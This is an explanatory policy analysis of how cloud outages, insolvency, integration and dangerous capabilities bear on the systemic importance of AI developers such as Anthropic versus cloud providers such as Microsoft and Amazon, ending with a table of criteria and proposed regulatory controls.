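On 13 November thousands of people reported that Claude was down. TRT Haber's *Küresel çapta kesinti* links the problem to Microsoft's outage and reports that Anthropic had trouble with login checks and some connections to other software. The fault at Microsoft therefore disrupted an AI developer as well as hospitals and courts, whereas the August fault at Anthropic had no comparable effect on Microsoft.

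*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that infrastructure was the main cause of failures in Microsoft's language-model services. But *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorted 156 serious incidents into four types, three of which were not infrastructure failures: wrongly configured models, faults in the software that runs them, and operating mistakes. A supervisor who inspected only data centres would miss those three.

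The largest cloud providers are currently more critical than the AI developers when service is interrupted, because a cloud failure stops AI models and many other services. The providers are also hard to avoid. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Anthropic computing power, resell Claude and compete with it. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

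The gap could narrow from both sides. Anthropic is building its own dedicated infrastructure. This would make it less dependent on competitors' clouds, but it would also put its models and more of its data centres under one management.

In December 2026 Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic congresswoman from Seattle, proposed a law that would stop a company from owning both AI infrastructure and AI systems (Saxena, 2026, *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*). Amazon would have to choose between its cloud and its models. A cloud provider without its own model would have less reason to favour one developer over another, which matters if models become interchangeable and data centres do not. The split would not make outages rarer, because developers renting space in the same building would still lose power together.

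Cloud providers matter less for harmful operation. They can refuse to host a dangerous model, but the developer trains it, tests it and decides who may use it.

The tests therefore rank the same company very differently. By size, Anthropic is among the most important companies in the world, and some investors valued it at $1.5 trillion before it sold shares. It would probably rank well below Microsoft by the number of critical services that would stop within a day without it. Its insolvency would matter a great deal to Broadcom and some private lenders, but much less to a hospital that uses Claude. It would rank near the top on dangerous capabilities.

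| Criterion | Evidence in late 2026 | Direction | Control it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Anthropic's quarterly revenue was 12 times that of a year earlier | Rising | None by itself; useful for choosing whom to examine |
| Insolvency | Large losses for lenders, guarantors and suppliers; Claude could probably keep running | Exposure rising | Limits and disclosure for lenders; a funded wind-down plan for the developer |
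| Interruption at the developer | Outages of two to three and a half hours, with little reported harm to critical services | Rising | Incident reports now; designation under DORA once financial firms depend on a developer |
| Interruption at the cloud provider | Outages of 8 and 24 hours that stopped payments and delayed trials | High | Existing designation, with compulsory tests of backup suppliers |
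| Integration | Widespread use of AI, but few figures on critical work or fallbacks | Rising | Registers of AI suppliers in health and government, like those DORA requires in finance |
| Commodification | Older abilities get cheaper fast; the newest still earn high margins | Rising for older abilities, unclear for the newest | Practice in switching; fair-access rules for data centres if they become the bottleneck |
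| Harmful operation | The newest models can find and exploit software flaws | Rising | Government testing and a legal power to halt a model, however few people use it |
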